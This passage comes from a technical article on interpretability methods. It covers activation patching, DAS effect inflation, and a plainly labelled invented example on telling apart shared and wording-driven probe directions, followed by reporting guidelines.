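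A simpler safeguard is to compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole activation moves the output by 3 and a learned part moves it by 5, the rest must move it by −2, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept more cleanly. On one benchmark, patching directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) typically had two to three times the effect of patching the whole activation. In their own experiments, training DAS to match the natural effect instead of maximising the new answer's probability removed most of the excess.

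By this standard, even the successful direction in GPT-2 Small has an inflated effect. It reversed the choice of name on 75 percent of prompts, compared with 55 percent for the whole residual stream. The evidence about which components write to and read from the direction still supports it, but part of its effect probably comes from the training objective. But the comparison can't detect every dormant pathway, because in the small copying network the misleading direction and the whole activation both give an output of 5.

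To estimate how large the effect of a patch from task A to task B should be, a patch between two task B problems is a better reference than a patch of the whole activation from task A. The whole activation also carries task A's names and format, which can push the answer away from the prediction on task B.

### An invented example with a cosine of 0.7

On task A, a model reads the prices in two shops and names the cheaper shop. On task B, it reads the dates of two events and names the earlier event. For each task, a researcher fits a probe direction that predicts whether the first item is the answer, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7. The claim to test is that the same components compare the numbers on both tasks and pass the result to the same later components.

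In control task C, the model reads about two shops and names the one with a red door. The task requires no comparison of numbers, but the answer is again the first or second item, so it tests whether the direction only marks an item's position.

In the patching test, the researcher copies the activation's value along the probe direction from a price problem whose answer is the first shop into a date problem whose answer is the second event. If the two tasks share a mechanism, the model should then name the first event, which the price problem never mentions.

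| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% of cosines with shuffled labels are below 0.25, and the cosine with task C is 0.15 | Neither noise nor the position of the answer explains 0.7 |
| Within-task agreement | 0.80 on each task, with new prompts and wording | The corrected cosine is 0.88 |
| Transfer | The AUC of A's probe is 0.94 on B and 0.55 on C | The readable signal is specific to comparisons |
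| Ablation of A's top ten heads | Accuracy falls by 35 points on A, 31 on B and 3 on C, and by at most 4 with layer-matched heads | A and B depend on the same heads, and C does not |
| Patching from A to B | The predicted event appears in 76% of cases, compared with 4% for a patch with the same value, 6% for random directions and 80% between two date problems | The value means the same thing on both tasks |
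| Tracing readers | The same four heads carry most of the effect on each task | The tasks share readers |

The original cosine could also be 0.7 in a study where the claim fails.

| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The shuffled cosines are the same as before, but the cosine with task C is 0.68 | An unrelated task is almost as similar |
| Within-task agreement | 0.95 with the same wording and 0.45 with new wording, while the cosine between A and B falls to 0.10 with different wording | The corrected cosine is 0.22, so wording caused most of the similarity |
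| Transfer | The AUC is 0.93 with the same wording and 0.58 with new wording | The probe mostly detects wording |
| Ablation of A's top ten heads | Accuracy falls by 35 points on A, 2 on B and 2 on C | B does not visibly depend on A's heads |
| Patching from A to B | The predicted event appears in 7% of cases, compared with 80% between two date problems | The method works, but A's value does not work on B |
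| Tracing readers | The patch has almost no effect to trace | There is no evidence of shared readers |

Real results will often be mixed. If patching works but ablation damages only task A, different components may write the same direction on the two tasks, or task B may have a backup. Finding which components write task B's direction would help to decide. If ablation damages A, B and C equally, the heads are probably general-purpose, even if the direction is shared. If ablation damages A and B but patching between them fails, the same heads may write the result in different directions on the two tasks. Fitting a rotation between the tasks, as Juan and colleagues did for numbers in text and images, would test this.

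### What to report and what to claim

A report on similar probe directions should include:

- the layer, token, fitting method and number of prompts for each direction;
- the cosine, its null baseline, the agreement within each task and the cosines with unrelated concepts;
- transfer in both directions, with new wording;
- the overlap between components, compared with layer-matched lists, unrelated tasks and repeated extractions for one task;
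- ablation damage on both tasks and on an unrelated task that the model can do, measured in log-probability on new prompts;
- how often patching gives the predicted answer, compared with control patches and patches within one task;
- any components that the tests left out, such as MLP layers.

The hardest claim to support is that two tasks use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They generate variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of the other network's variants as closely as those of its own variants, allowing for a linear transformation.

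Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on transformers hard-coded with six known algorithms for detecting whether a list is a permutation. The scores distinguished all six. They averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. For pretrained models, Sun and Toneva make the variants by changing components outside a known circuit, so the result may depend on which of several valid circuits they start from.

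The table below gives the evidence needed for each of the four strengths of "shared mechanism" defined in the first section.

| Evidence, each row adding to the one above | Claim it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The cosine and transfer hold up against baselines and new wording | Same readable information | Whether the model uses the direction |
| Changing the activation along the direction affects both tasks as predicted, and more than control directions do | Same causally used direction | Which components write and read it |
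| The same components write and read the signal, and unrelated tasks depend on them much less | Same writers and readers | What the components compute, and whether other parts differ |
| Intermediate values work across tasks at each step, and the components perform the same operations in the same order | Same algorithm, at the stated level of detail | Whether the tasks differ in finer details |
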